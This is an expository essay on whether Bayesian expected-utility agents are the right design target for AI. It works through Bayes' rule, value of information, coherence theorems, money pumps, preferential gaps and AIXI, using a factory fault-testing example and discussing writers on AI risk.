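# Bayesian expected-utility agents as a design target in AI, and whether greater rationality yields superhuman performance

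## What a Bayesian expected-utility agent is and what is claimed for it

A Bayesian expected-utility agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it receives evidence, and takes the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probabilities. Economists have long used such an agent, called *Homo economicus*, as a simplified picture of a person. In artificial intelligence, it is called the rational agent model and is an ideal for engineers to approximate in a machine.

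In their 2012 book chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the long-run risks of AI, wrote that people are more like Homer Simpson, the impulsive father in the television cartoon, than *Homo economicus*. They argued that engineers could build machines far more rational than people, and that those machines would gain "the benefits of rational thought and action". They also called the rational agent model "a mature paradigm in current AI design".

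That passage contains three claims: that AI designers already have a settled working method in the rational agent model, that engineers can build machines that fit the model much better than people do, and that a machine that fits the model better will do better at its tasks. Any of these could be true without the others. A field may have a mature design method that produces machines no more consistent than people, and a perfectly consistent machine may still lose to a person who knows more.

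### The aim in economics and in AI

Others have stated the same design aim. In a 2015 article in *Science*, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI as an attempt to build a synthetic *Homo economicus*, which they called *machina economicus*. In a Harvard SEAS interview published the same day, *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes said that economics and AI share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about other agents. According to the interview's introduction, well-conceived algorithms make rational decisions where people may not. But Parkes does not expect AI to be fully rational, because some problems are too hard for any machine to solve optimally, and he thinks *machina economicus* may need its own economic theory.

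The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour, even without much help from their designers.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, states the aim most broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In what he calls AI's "standard model", designers set an objective and the machine chooses actions that it can expect to achieve that objective. His examples include a program that finds the most efficient sequence of steps to a goal in a world without chance, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to collect as much reward as it can over time. The first needs no probabilities, and the second need not involve an explicit prior. The breadth of the standard model is therefore good evidence that AI is built around objectives, but weaker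 evidence that it is built on Bayesian probability, the approach the 2012 chapter described.

Some definitions of *Homo economicus* include assumptions that the rational agent model does not. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (2011) defines him as a maximiser of expected utility with a clear, complete and consistent order of preferences, which is close to the AI definition. The comparison with Homer Simpson comes from a 2010 paper that Stefan Schneider wrote for Deutsche Bank Research, and his version of the model adds self-interest and, in its pure form, complete information. He lists nine ways in which psychological experiments contradict it. Some are failures of rationality, such as changing a decision when the problem is reworded or valuing a thing more because one owns it. But his list also includes altruism and risk aversion, which are both consistent with maximising expected utility.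 An agent may put a high utility on a stranger's welfare. It may also prefer a sure 50 to an even chance of 110 or nothing, if the next 60 is worth less to it than the first 50. Some of the difference between people and *Homo economicus* therefore reflects a narrow definition of him, and a machine that matched him in those respects would be more selfish and more willing to take financial risks than people are, without reasoning any better.

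Four years before the chapter, the economist Robin Hanson had questioned the contrast between economic agents and machines. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* of late 2008 was an argument on the blog Overcoming Bias, chiefly over how abruptly machine intelligence might take off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that Hanson filled his analyses with black boxes that Hanson assumed were much like humans. Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, found this odd, since economists are usually criticized for modeling agents who are unlike humans because they live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists cannot tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. His list of what a better model of AIs would add included copying, backups, variable speed, trade in mind parts and minds open to inspection, but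 not greater rationality.

This point is about models, however, and does not refute the claim about results. Hanson himself compares such assumptions to the frictionless surface that physicists assume to make a calculation tractable. Using the assumption is not evidence that people reason well. If they reason badly, a model that leaves out their errors also leaves out whatever a better reasoner would gain over them. Hanson's published reply to the 2012 chapter, reproduced in the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, does not return to the matter. It is about conflict between generations with different values, but it also records a further reason why Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted machines of this design, which is that a clearly definable utility function gives the builders a place to write down the goals.

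### Probabilities, utilities and the best action

Suppose that one factory machine in ten has a hidden fault. A test sounds an alarm for 90% of the faulty machines, and also, wrongly, for 20% of the sound ones. The agent's *prior* is the probability it holds before it takes account of the test, here 0.1. Its *posterior* is the probability it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

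P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis (the machine is faulty), E is the evidence (the alarm), and the bar means "given". Out of 1,000 machines, 100 are faulty, and 90 of those set off the alarm. The other 900 work properly, but 180 of them set it off too. So 90 of the 270 alarms are real, and the posterior probability of a fault after an alarm is one third. If there is no alarm, it is 10 in 730, or about 1.4%.

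Probabilities alone do not settle what to do. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and a cost is simply negative utility. By Russell's account Antoine Arnauld proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome, and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 replaced money with utility as the thing to be valued. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. The *expected utility* of an action is the utility of each outcome it might have, times the probability of that outcome, added up, and the best action is the one for which this total is highest:

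EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, E) × U(o)

best action = argmax EU(a)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, and "argmax" means the action that makes the quantity largest. Suppose an unrepaired fault costs 40, and a repair costs 10 and always works. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 1/3, so leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of 40 × 1/3, about 13.3, and the agent pays 10 for the repair instead. It should repair whenever the probability of a fault is above the price of the repair divided by 40, which is 0.25 at a price of 10.

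An agent that acts many times has to consider its later actions when choosing each one. A slide in *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011) gives the general rule. The agent assigns a utility to every complete history of sensations and a probability to each history given its actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected utility over all possible sequences of future sensations, assuming it will choose its later actions by the same rule. AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's ideal agent with unlimited computing power, follows a rule of this form. Even with two possible sensations per step and thirty steps to go, the expected-utility sum has over a billion terms.

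### What a test is worth

Without the test, the agent in the factory leaves every machine alone, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 costs 4 on average and a repair costs 10. With the test, it repairs only the machines that trigger the alarm. These are 27% of machines, and repairing them at 10 each costs an average of 2.7 per machine tested. One machine in a hundred is faulty but does not trigger the alarm, which adds 0.4. The test therefore lowers the expected cost from 4 to 3.1, and the difference of 0.9 is its *value of information*. The agent should pay up to 0.9 for the test.

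For an agent that updates correctly, a free test can never be worth less than nothing in expectation. Whatever the result, the agent could still do what it would have done without the test, and the expected utility of doing so, averaged over the results, is exactly what it was before. Choosing afresh after each result can only raise it:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) = max EU(a)

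where e runs over the possible results and each "max" picks the best action. The two sides are equal when no result would change the choice. That happens in the factory if a repair costs 20. The threshold is then 0.5, the posterior after an alarm is still one third, and a correct agent leaves the machine alone whether or not the alarm sounds. The test is as informative as before, and it is worth nothing.

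In the Harvard SEAS interview, Parkes describes an everyday use of the same weighing, in which an assistant reads a person's incoming messages and decides which ones justify interrupting a meeting. It compares the value of the information with how disruptive the interruption would be.

### When an error of reasoning costs something

An agent that ignores the base rate, the one-in-ten frequency of faults, badly overestimates the chance of a fault. It knows that the test catches 90% of faults, so when the alarm sounds it concludes that a fault is 90% likely, when the correct figure is one third.

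An error in reasoning causes a loss only when it changes a choice. When repairs cost 10, the mistake causes no loss, because both 0.9 and one third are above the threshold of 0.25, and the mistaken agent repairs exactly the machines that the correct agent repairs. Any belief between 0.25 and 1 would lead to the same repairs. When repairs cost 20, the threshold is 0.5, which lies between the two beliefs. The mistaken agent then pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 13.3, wasting about 6.7 at every alarm. Averaged over all machines, its expected cost is 5.8, compared with 4 without the test, so the free information has made it worse off.

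The strongest form of the claim about results appears in Muehlhauser's *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* (2011), which holds that breaking the laws of probability lowers a person's chances of reaching true beliefs, and that breaking the laws of decision theory lowers their chances of achieving their goals. The repair at 10 shows that breaking a law of probability need not make someone less likely to achieve their goals. Muehlhauser himself concedes in the same essay that some people he knows would get further by studying rationality less and developing their social skills more. Schneider, the source of the Homer Simpson comparison, is even more reserved about the gains. He writes that mental shortcuts usually work well enough, though they often distort perception too, and that an investor who corrects for the distortions may avoid wrong decisions but has no guarantee of above-average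 performance.

A defender of the 2012 claim has a good reply, which is that an agent rarely faces one price. Let the cost of repair vary evenly between 0 and 40. The agent that believes 0.9 now repairs at every price up to 36, when it should stop at 13.3, and its average loss works out at about 6.4 per alarm. The general formula for this spread of prices is

average loss = 20 × (stated probability − correct probability)²

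If an agent faces a wide enough variety of choices, almost any error in its beliefs will make it choose wrongly in some of them. But the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors lose little. In a factory where a fault costs 40, a belief that is off by 0.05 loses 0.05 per alarm. How much a more rational machine gains over people therefore depends on how large people's errors are and how many of their choices lie close to a threshold, neither of which can be worked out by arithmetic alone.

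### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

*Coherence* is the agreement of an agent's beliefs with the laws of probability, and of its preferences with the axioms of expected utility. A coherent agent's posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average out to its prior. The agent that ignores the base rate breaks this rule. Suppose its prior is 0.1, its posterior is 0.9 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence, and it knows that alarms come 27% of the time. Its posteriors then average about 0.32. Omohundro has this sort of incoherence in mind when he warns in his slide that irrational agents are exploitable. The standard way to make the warning precise is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens.

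An agent's opinions can be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, even if none of them is right. For example, an agent with a prior of 0.5 for a fault can apply Bayes' rule correctly and arrive at 0.82 after an alarm. If a repair costs 20, it wastes the same 6.7 per alarm as the agent that ignores the base rate.

*Accuracy* is how close an agent's stated probabilities are to what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Calibration* is a weaker property. An agent is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. If 10% of machines are faulty, an agent that ignores the test and gives every machine a 10% chance of a fault is perfectly calibrated,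 but it cannot tell which machines to repair.

| Agent | Stated probability after alarm / after silence | Brier score | Cost per machine, repair at 10 | Cost per machine, repair at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.1 | 0.33 / 0.01 | 0.070 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Never looks at the test | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.090 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ignores the base rate | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.162 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.5 | 0.82 / 0.11 | 0.140 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

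When repairs cost 10, the agent that ignores the base rate beats the calibrated agent that ignores the test, even though it is incoherent and has the worst Brier score of the four. When repairs cost 20, the order reverses. The case for the model rests on the fact that no agent beats the correct Bayesian in either column. But an agent can fall well short of the correct Bayesian's standard and still do just as well, and being coherent does not prevent an agent from doing much worse.

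### Whose utility, and who keeps the score

These calculations assume that the figure of 40 is correct, and Russell objects to the standard model because it relies on this kind of assumption. He argues that outside artificial settings such as chess, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever objectives they stated. Suppose the designer enters a loss of 40 for an unrepaired fault, but the owner's true loss is 100. A repair costs 20. The Bayesian agent, reasoning correctly from the figure of 40, leaves the machine alone after an alarm, which gives the owner a true expected loss of 33.3. The agent that ignores the base rate spends 20 on the repair and does better, by luck. In the Harvard SEAS interview, Parkes gives the example of a car instructed to reach the city as fast as possible, which might run red lights after weighing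 the chance of getting caught.

Russell's remedy keeps probability and utility but makes the machine uncertain about the objective, with human behaviour as its evidence. He notes that if no further evidence could ever arrive, the machine might as well work with the average of the possible objectives. If evidence can arrive, the machine should not just act on the average. Suppose the loss from a fault is equally likely to be 40 or 100. Using the average of 70, a repair costing 20 is worth making after an alarm. If the machine can ask the owner first, it repairs when the answer is 100 and holds off when the answer is 40, which lowers the expected cost after an alarm from 20 to about 16.7. Asking, like any other test, therefore has a value of information, here about 3.3.

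Nobody can observe a utility function directly, so the claim that people maximise utility is, as Schneider points out, partly a tautology. The economist Gary Becker could argue that a heavy smoker maximises his utility because he presumably minds quitting more than losing years of life. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, any behaviour can be described as rational, including a machine's, and the claim that more rational agents get more of what they want becomes impossible to refute. Schneider names two tests of rationality. One is internal consistency, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A machine can pass this test and still do badly at its job. The other test compares the choice with the best solution under some normative criterion, such as the highest expected value.

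The 2012 claim about results depends on *transfer*, which neither check establishes. Transfer means that a gain in coherence, or in closeness to the rational agent model, produces better results on an outside measure, such as games won, money earned or forecasts that come true. *Superhuman performance* also requires better results than the best people get at the same task, and those people may have information that the agent lacks. For example, a mechanic who has never heard of Bayes' rule but can tell by ear which machines are faulty repairs only those. If each repair costs 10, the mechanic's average cost is 1 per machine, compared with 3.1 for the agent that updates flawlessly but has a mediocre test.

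## Theorems about the cost of inconsistent beliefs and preferences

The mechanic who finds faults by ear beats the correct Bayesian because he has better information. But defenders of the rational agent model argue that an agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences needlessly gives something up, whatever it knows or wants. Of the mathematical results that bear on this claim, some are about beliefs alone, some are about preferences alone, and the most famous is not about losses. Writers on AI often cite them together as if each proved the whole claim.

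### Preferences that fit a utility function

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
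- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when both come with the same alternative Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

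The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For the factory agent, these are losing 40 and losing nothing. By continuity, the agent finds some risk of losing 40 exactly as bad as paying 10 for certain. That risk is 25% for this agent, so paying 10 has a utility of 0.75. Once every outcome has a utility, independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble between the best and the worst. The lottery then reduces to one such gamble, and the probability of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. A more cautious agent might find a 15% risk as bad as paying 10. Its utility for paying 10 would be 0.85, and it would satisfy the axioms just as well.

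The theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. It does not involve bets, opponents or losses, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) points out in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. An agent that would rather lose 40 than lose nothing also meets those conditions if its preferences are consistent.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's later theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. If an agent would rather bet on a fault in machine A than on a fault in machine B for the same prize, it treats the fault in A as more probable. Savage's axioms make such comparisons consistent and numerous enough to determine a single probability for every event. His theorem is more useful for AI because few real problems come with known probabilities, but it doesn't limit how inaccurate the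 agent's probabilities can be.

People often violate independence. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais, in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on a website of mathematical explanations. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yet the 45% and 50% gambles are simply the original two options, played only if a fair coin lands tails. With the utility of winning nothing set at 0, the preferences require

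U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m) and 0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m)

and these contradict each other.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

According to the Dutch book theorem, an agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss if and only if its beliefs break the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician behind the theorem, treated an agent's probability for an event as the price at which it will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite will therefore buy a ticket on each, for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of the tickets pays 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.2. If it gave 0.4 to each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 0.8 and collect 1.

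The same method works for laws that connect different events. The probability that Q and R both happen must equal the probability of Q times the probability of R given Q. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay describes an agent that prices Q at 0.60, R given Q at 0.70, and both at 0.20, although 0.60 times 0.70 is 0.42. A bookmaker sells the agent ten tickets on Q and ten on R given Q, and buys ten tickets on both from it. The tickets on R given Q are refunded if Q fails. The bookmaker gains 4 if Q fails and 1 if Q happens.

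A related theorem about learning shows that if an agent plans to update by any rule other than Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows the plan can guarantee it a loss. The factory agent that ignores the base rate is an example. Before the test, it accepts 0.09 as the price of a ticket that pays if the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds, and 0.27 as the price of a ticket that pays if the alarm sounds. The bookmaker buys the first ticket from the agent and sells the agent nine-tenths of the second for 0.243. If the alarm stays silent, both tickets are worthless and the bookmaker keeps 0.153. If the alarm sounds, the bookmaker pays out 0.9 on the second ticket. But the agent now believes that a fault is 90% likely, so it buys the first ticket back for 0.9, and the bookmaker again keeps 0.153.

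These results assume an agent that will buy or sell a bet at the same price, in any quantity, and that values each unit of money equally. Yudkowsky grants that no sensible bookmaker behaves like this, because a customer who chooses which side of a bet to take may well know something the bookmaker doesn't. He treats the betting as shorthand for a longer argument about wasting things one wants. But the assumption matters, because an agent with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 that declines to bet loses nothing. The theorems also constrain only probabilities, so an agent with coherent probabilities may still choose in a way that no utility function fits.

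### Forecasts that lose whatever happens

Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy rather than money. De Finetti began it, and the philosopher James Joyce developed it in 1998. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). It applies to *proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimises its expected penalty only by stating the probability it holds. Under squared error, which is proper, a forecaster that assigns an event a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

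Predd and colleagues consider forecasts for a finite list of events, scored by adding up the penalties that a continuous proper scoring rule gives for each event. They prove that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty however the events turn out. They also prove that if a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every case.

An agent that gives probability 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite has a summed squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the event happens. The coherent forecast (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.50 in either case. Coherent forecasts lie on the line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (0.5, 0.5) is the point on that line nearest to (0.6, 0.6). By Pythagoras, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to each truth by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.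 The general proof follows the same steps with a measure of distance suited to the scoring rule.

The argument for coherence depends on the scoring rule. Under absolute error, (0.6, 0.6) scores 1 whether or not the event happens, and no coherent forecast beats that in both cases. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the argument still holds when the assumption that penalties add up is replaced with much weaker conditions.

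The theorem is attractive because the improvement requires no new information. An agent that notices its 0.6 and 0.6 can move to 0.5 and 0.5 and be certain of a better score. But the improvement is only 0.02, and the only coherent forecasts certain to beat (0.6, 0.6) are those that give the event a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. The coherent forecast (0.1, 0.9) scores 1.62 if the event occurs, more than three times the incoherent agent's penalty of 0.52. A coherent forecaster can also do worse on average. For events that happen half the time, one who always says 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.58.

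For every incoherent agent, some coherent agent is sure to be more accurate, but a coherent agent picked at random may be far less accurate. The theorem compares an agent only with a corrected version of itself, not with a person who has other evidence.

### Choosing a policy and gathering evidence

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to connecting beliefs with decisions. It is about policies, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. One policy *dominates* another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. In Thornley's summary, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. An agent that avoids dominated policies therefore acts as if it had a prior, even if it did not start with one.

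The factory has four simple policies. The costs below are based on the original prices of 10 for a repair and 40 for an unrepaired fault.

| Policy | Average cost if faulty | Average cost if sound | Prior for which it is best | Average cost when 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 40 | 0 | below 0.07 | 4.0 |
| Repair after an alarm | 13 | 2 | 0.07 to 0.73 | 3.1 |
| Always repair | 10 | 10 | above 0.73 | 10.0 |
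| Repair only after silence | 37 | 8 | none | 10.9 |

Wald's theorem rules out repairing a machine only after silence, because that is worse than repairing it after an alarm, whether or not the machine is faulty. The theorem does not rule out repairing every machine, which costs more than three times as much as the best policy in this factory. Repairing every machine suits an agent that expects most of them to be faulty, and the theorem does not show that this expectation is mistaken.

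Wald's result also begins with a table of losses, so it assumes that the agent can already rank all the outcomes. Thornley stresses this assumption because it means the theorem cannot show that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to avoid dominated policies.

I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 is the general form of the inequality used to value the factory's test, but it calculates the expectation from the agent's own probabilities. Suppose that repairs cost 20 and that the agent starts with a prior of 0.4 when the true frequency of faults is 0.1. Without the test, it leaves every machine alone, at a true average cost of 4 per machine. With the test, its posterior after an alarm is 0.75, so it repairs the machine. It expects the test to save 4.8 per machine, but the true average cost rises to 5.8, so the free information makes the agent worse off even though it followed Good's advice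 correctly.

### Money pumps

The corresponding argument about preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. The dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps, he is back with the full professorship and has lost $60.

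An academic who knows about the offers in advance can avoid this loss. He sees that he would accept the last swap, so accepting the one before it would return him to the full professorship with less money. He therefore stops at the assistant post. Gustafsson responds by reordering the offers. The dean first offers to end the matter and let him keep the full professorship for a small fee. If he refuses, he may take the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. At the last offer, he would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. Knowing this, he would accept the associate post at the second offer. His first choice is therefore between the full professorship minus a fee and the associate post, and he pays the fee, even though he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

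This version of the money pump works against agents that plan ahead, and it requires them to trust their own later rationality only at points they could reach by choosing rationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump with the same advantage.

Yudkowsky builds a money pump from the Allais preferences. A switch is set to the $1 million option, and the agent will play only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, the agent prefers the chance of $5 million and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, it prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back. It would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the coin landed. *Money pumping* sketches a proof of a partial converse, that nobody can pump an agent with certainty if it satisfies independence. When such an agent trades for a lottery it prefers, at least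 one possible result is better than what it would otherwise have had, so no chain of trades is sure to return it to its starting point.

Gustafsson claims to have money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid any risk of a catastrophe, however small. It pays the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk as a one-in-ten risk. This looks odd, but it doesn't guarantee the agent a loss, because the penny buys a lower risk.

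### From exploitation to expected utility

Omohundro and Yudkowsky use arguments of this kind to predict what advanced AI will be like. They argue that an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. A sufficiently advanced system will not remain exploitable, because its designers, its competitors and perhaps the system itself will all press for such faults to be removed. It will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. According to Thornley, Omohundro claimed in his original 2007 paper to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but overlooked the completeness and continuity axioms.

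Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He names Wald's theorem as the real argument for expected utility, but admits that he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. He argues that many separate results support using probabilities and utilities, and that no rival theory has comparable support. That is a reasonable ground for using expected utility as a default, but each result still depends on its own assumptions, so together they do not prove the theory without assumptions. The derivation also has a gap because there is no money pump argument for the continuity axiom.

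The prediction that advanced systems will remove every such weakness is also doubtful. An agent loses nothing to a money pump until someone who knows its preferences and can supply the right goods offers the trades. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every director's preferences are transitive, yet such companies survive in competitive markets. Consistency is also a poor defence against most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters and better-informed traders, for example, can profit even when the victim's preferences contain no cycles.

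Removing the weakness takes effort that could have gone into learning more about the world, and perfect consistency takes a great deal of computing. Omohundro concedes in his slides that full rationality takes more resources than real systems have. A system with cyclic preferences also has a reason not to build a consistent successor. To break the cycle, the successor would have to drop or reverse one of those preferences, and it might then spend resources on an outcome that its builder likes less.

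Defenders can reply that inconsistency wastes resources even when no one is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky's best example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, a dialysis machine that saves three people costs $100,000, and $10,000 of training for nurses will save an expected 100 people. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the other two has put very different prices on a life, and could have saved more people with the same money. Apart from complications when options are too large for the remaining budget, the only way to avoid such waste is to act as if every life had the same price.

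This reply connects consistency to lives saved, the kind of outside measure needed to support the claim about superior results. But it depends on the estimates of lives saved being correct. An administrator who uses a perfectly consistent price per life but has bad estimates may save fewer people than a somewhat inconsistent but well-informed colleague.

These objections still allow a weaker prediction, that competition and design effort will probably push systems towards consistency in the situations they meet often, especially where mistakes are serious, and leave inconsistencies elsewhere. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that a powerful machine may still go in circles where avoiding them is too hard to compute, but that people will not be able to spot this, so the machine will look coherent to them. If so, expected utility is a useful approximation of such a system's behaviour, to be used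 alongside other models.

### Agents that decline to compare

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose that an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent such preferences, because assigning a number to each option implies that the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.

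Such an agent can start with the egg, swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, all without acting against a preference. But it doesn't have to make both swaps, so Gustafsson designed a money pump meant to force the loss with four offers in a row. First, the agent may pay $1 to keep the egg and stop. If it refuses, it may pay $2 to keep the egg and stop. If it refuses that, it may take the album. Finally, it may keep the egg for free or take the album and lose $1.

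Gustafsson reasons backwards with a principle of precaution, which tells the agent to avoid a path that might end in something worse and cannot end in anything it prefers. At the last offer, the agent might take the album minus $1, so it should take the album one step earlier. At the second offer, it might either pay the $2 or go on to the album, since it prefers neither to the other. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost it $2 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it pays the $1, although it could have refused every offer and kept the egg.

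Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not then pay $2 for it. One that has refused the album will not then take the album minus $1, but it can safely decline every offer and keep the egg. Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices.

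Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because they let the past affect the present. He argues that an option the agent has given up is a sunk cost, and that only the options still open should matter. This is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires. But Thornley is asking what machines will do, and on that question his argument is stronger, because nothing prevents an engineer from building a machine that remembers what it has refused. The money pump shows that an agent with preferential gaps needs a memory or some other safeguard, but not that it needs a utility function.

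In the comments on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to its title. He wrote that all theorems have assumptions, and he offered a theorem of his own. If an agent can state what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of moves extracts money from it, its preferences cannot form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. Shah agreed that it assumes completeness, since the agent must have a price for every move. The two also agreed that nobody can show from coherence arguments alone that an AI will pursue goals at all.

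### Whether the conclusion rules anything out

Even a complete proof that advanced machines maximise expected utility would leave open what they maximise. As with Becker's heavy smoker, any behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The academic who paid the dean $60 also maximises expected utility if he values holding each contract at the particular moment when the dean offered it.

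Gustafsson replies that two outcomes should count as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference, and he argues that a rational agent could not care whether it had earlier had the chance to keep a contract for free. This stops the academic from escaping by redescribing the full professorship. But the reply relies on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably want, which the axioms do not supply. Anyone who wants to predict a machine's behavior from the theory likewise has to know something about its goals first, perhaps from how its designers trained it, and that knowledge may contribute more to the prediction than the theory does.

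The difficulty disappears when someone outside the agent sets the scoring rule. In a chess match or a forecasting contest, losing counts as poor performance even if the machine is said to prefer it. Dominance arguments can then identify policies that score lower than some alternative in every possible case. Choosing well among the remaining policies depends on how accurate the machine's probabilities are.

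## Theory of agents with limited computation

None of the theorems about inconsistent agents accounts for the computation that reasoning requires. A real machine has to work out its probabilities and compare its options with finite time and memory, and the exact calculation often takes too long to finish before the machine must decide. If a designer cannot build the ideal agent, the next best machine may imitate it closely or may be rather different.

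### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is a model of a rational agent with no limit on computation. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and an unknown environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI treats every program that could be producing those observations and rewards as a hypothesis. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments get more weight, and AIXI drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with the actual observations or rewards. If only two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 13 bits, the shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

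Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The present cycle is k, the last is m, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The sum on the right runs over every program q that would output exactly these observations and rewards if the agent took these actions, and it serves as the probability of that future. The alternating "max" and "Σ" describe how the agent plans: it averages over what the environment might do and picks its best action at each step until the end of its lifetime. The formula leaves only the lifetime, the sets of actions and perceptions, and the universal machine U unspecified. U runs the programs, so choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language.

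No computer can evaluate this formula. Checking whether a program fits the history requires knowing whether it will ever produce its next output, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Hutter called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI with an unlimited future, as usually defined, is not limit-computable. Part of the reason is that when two actions are equally good, an algorithm may never be able to establish that they are equal. An agent can be limit-computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates the value of the future in a slightly different way.

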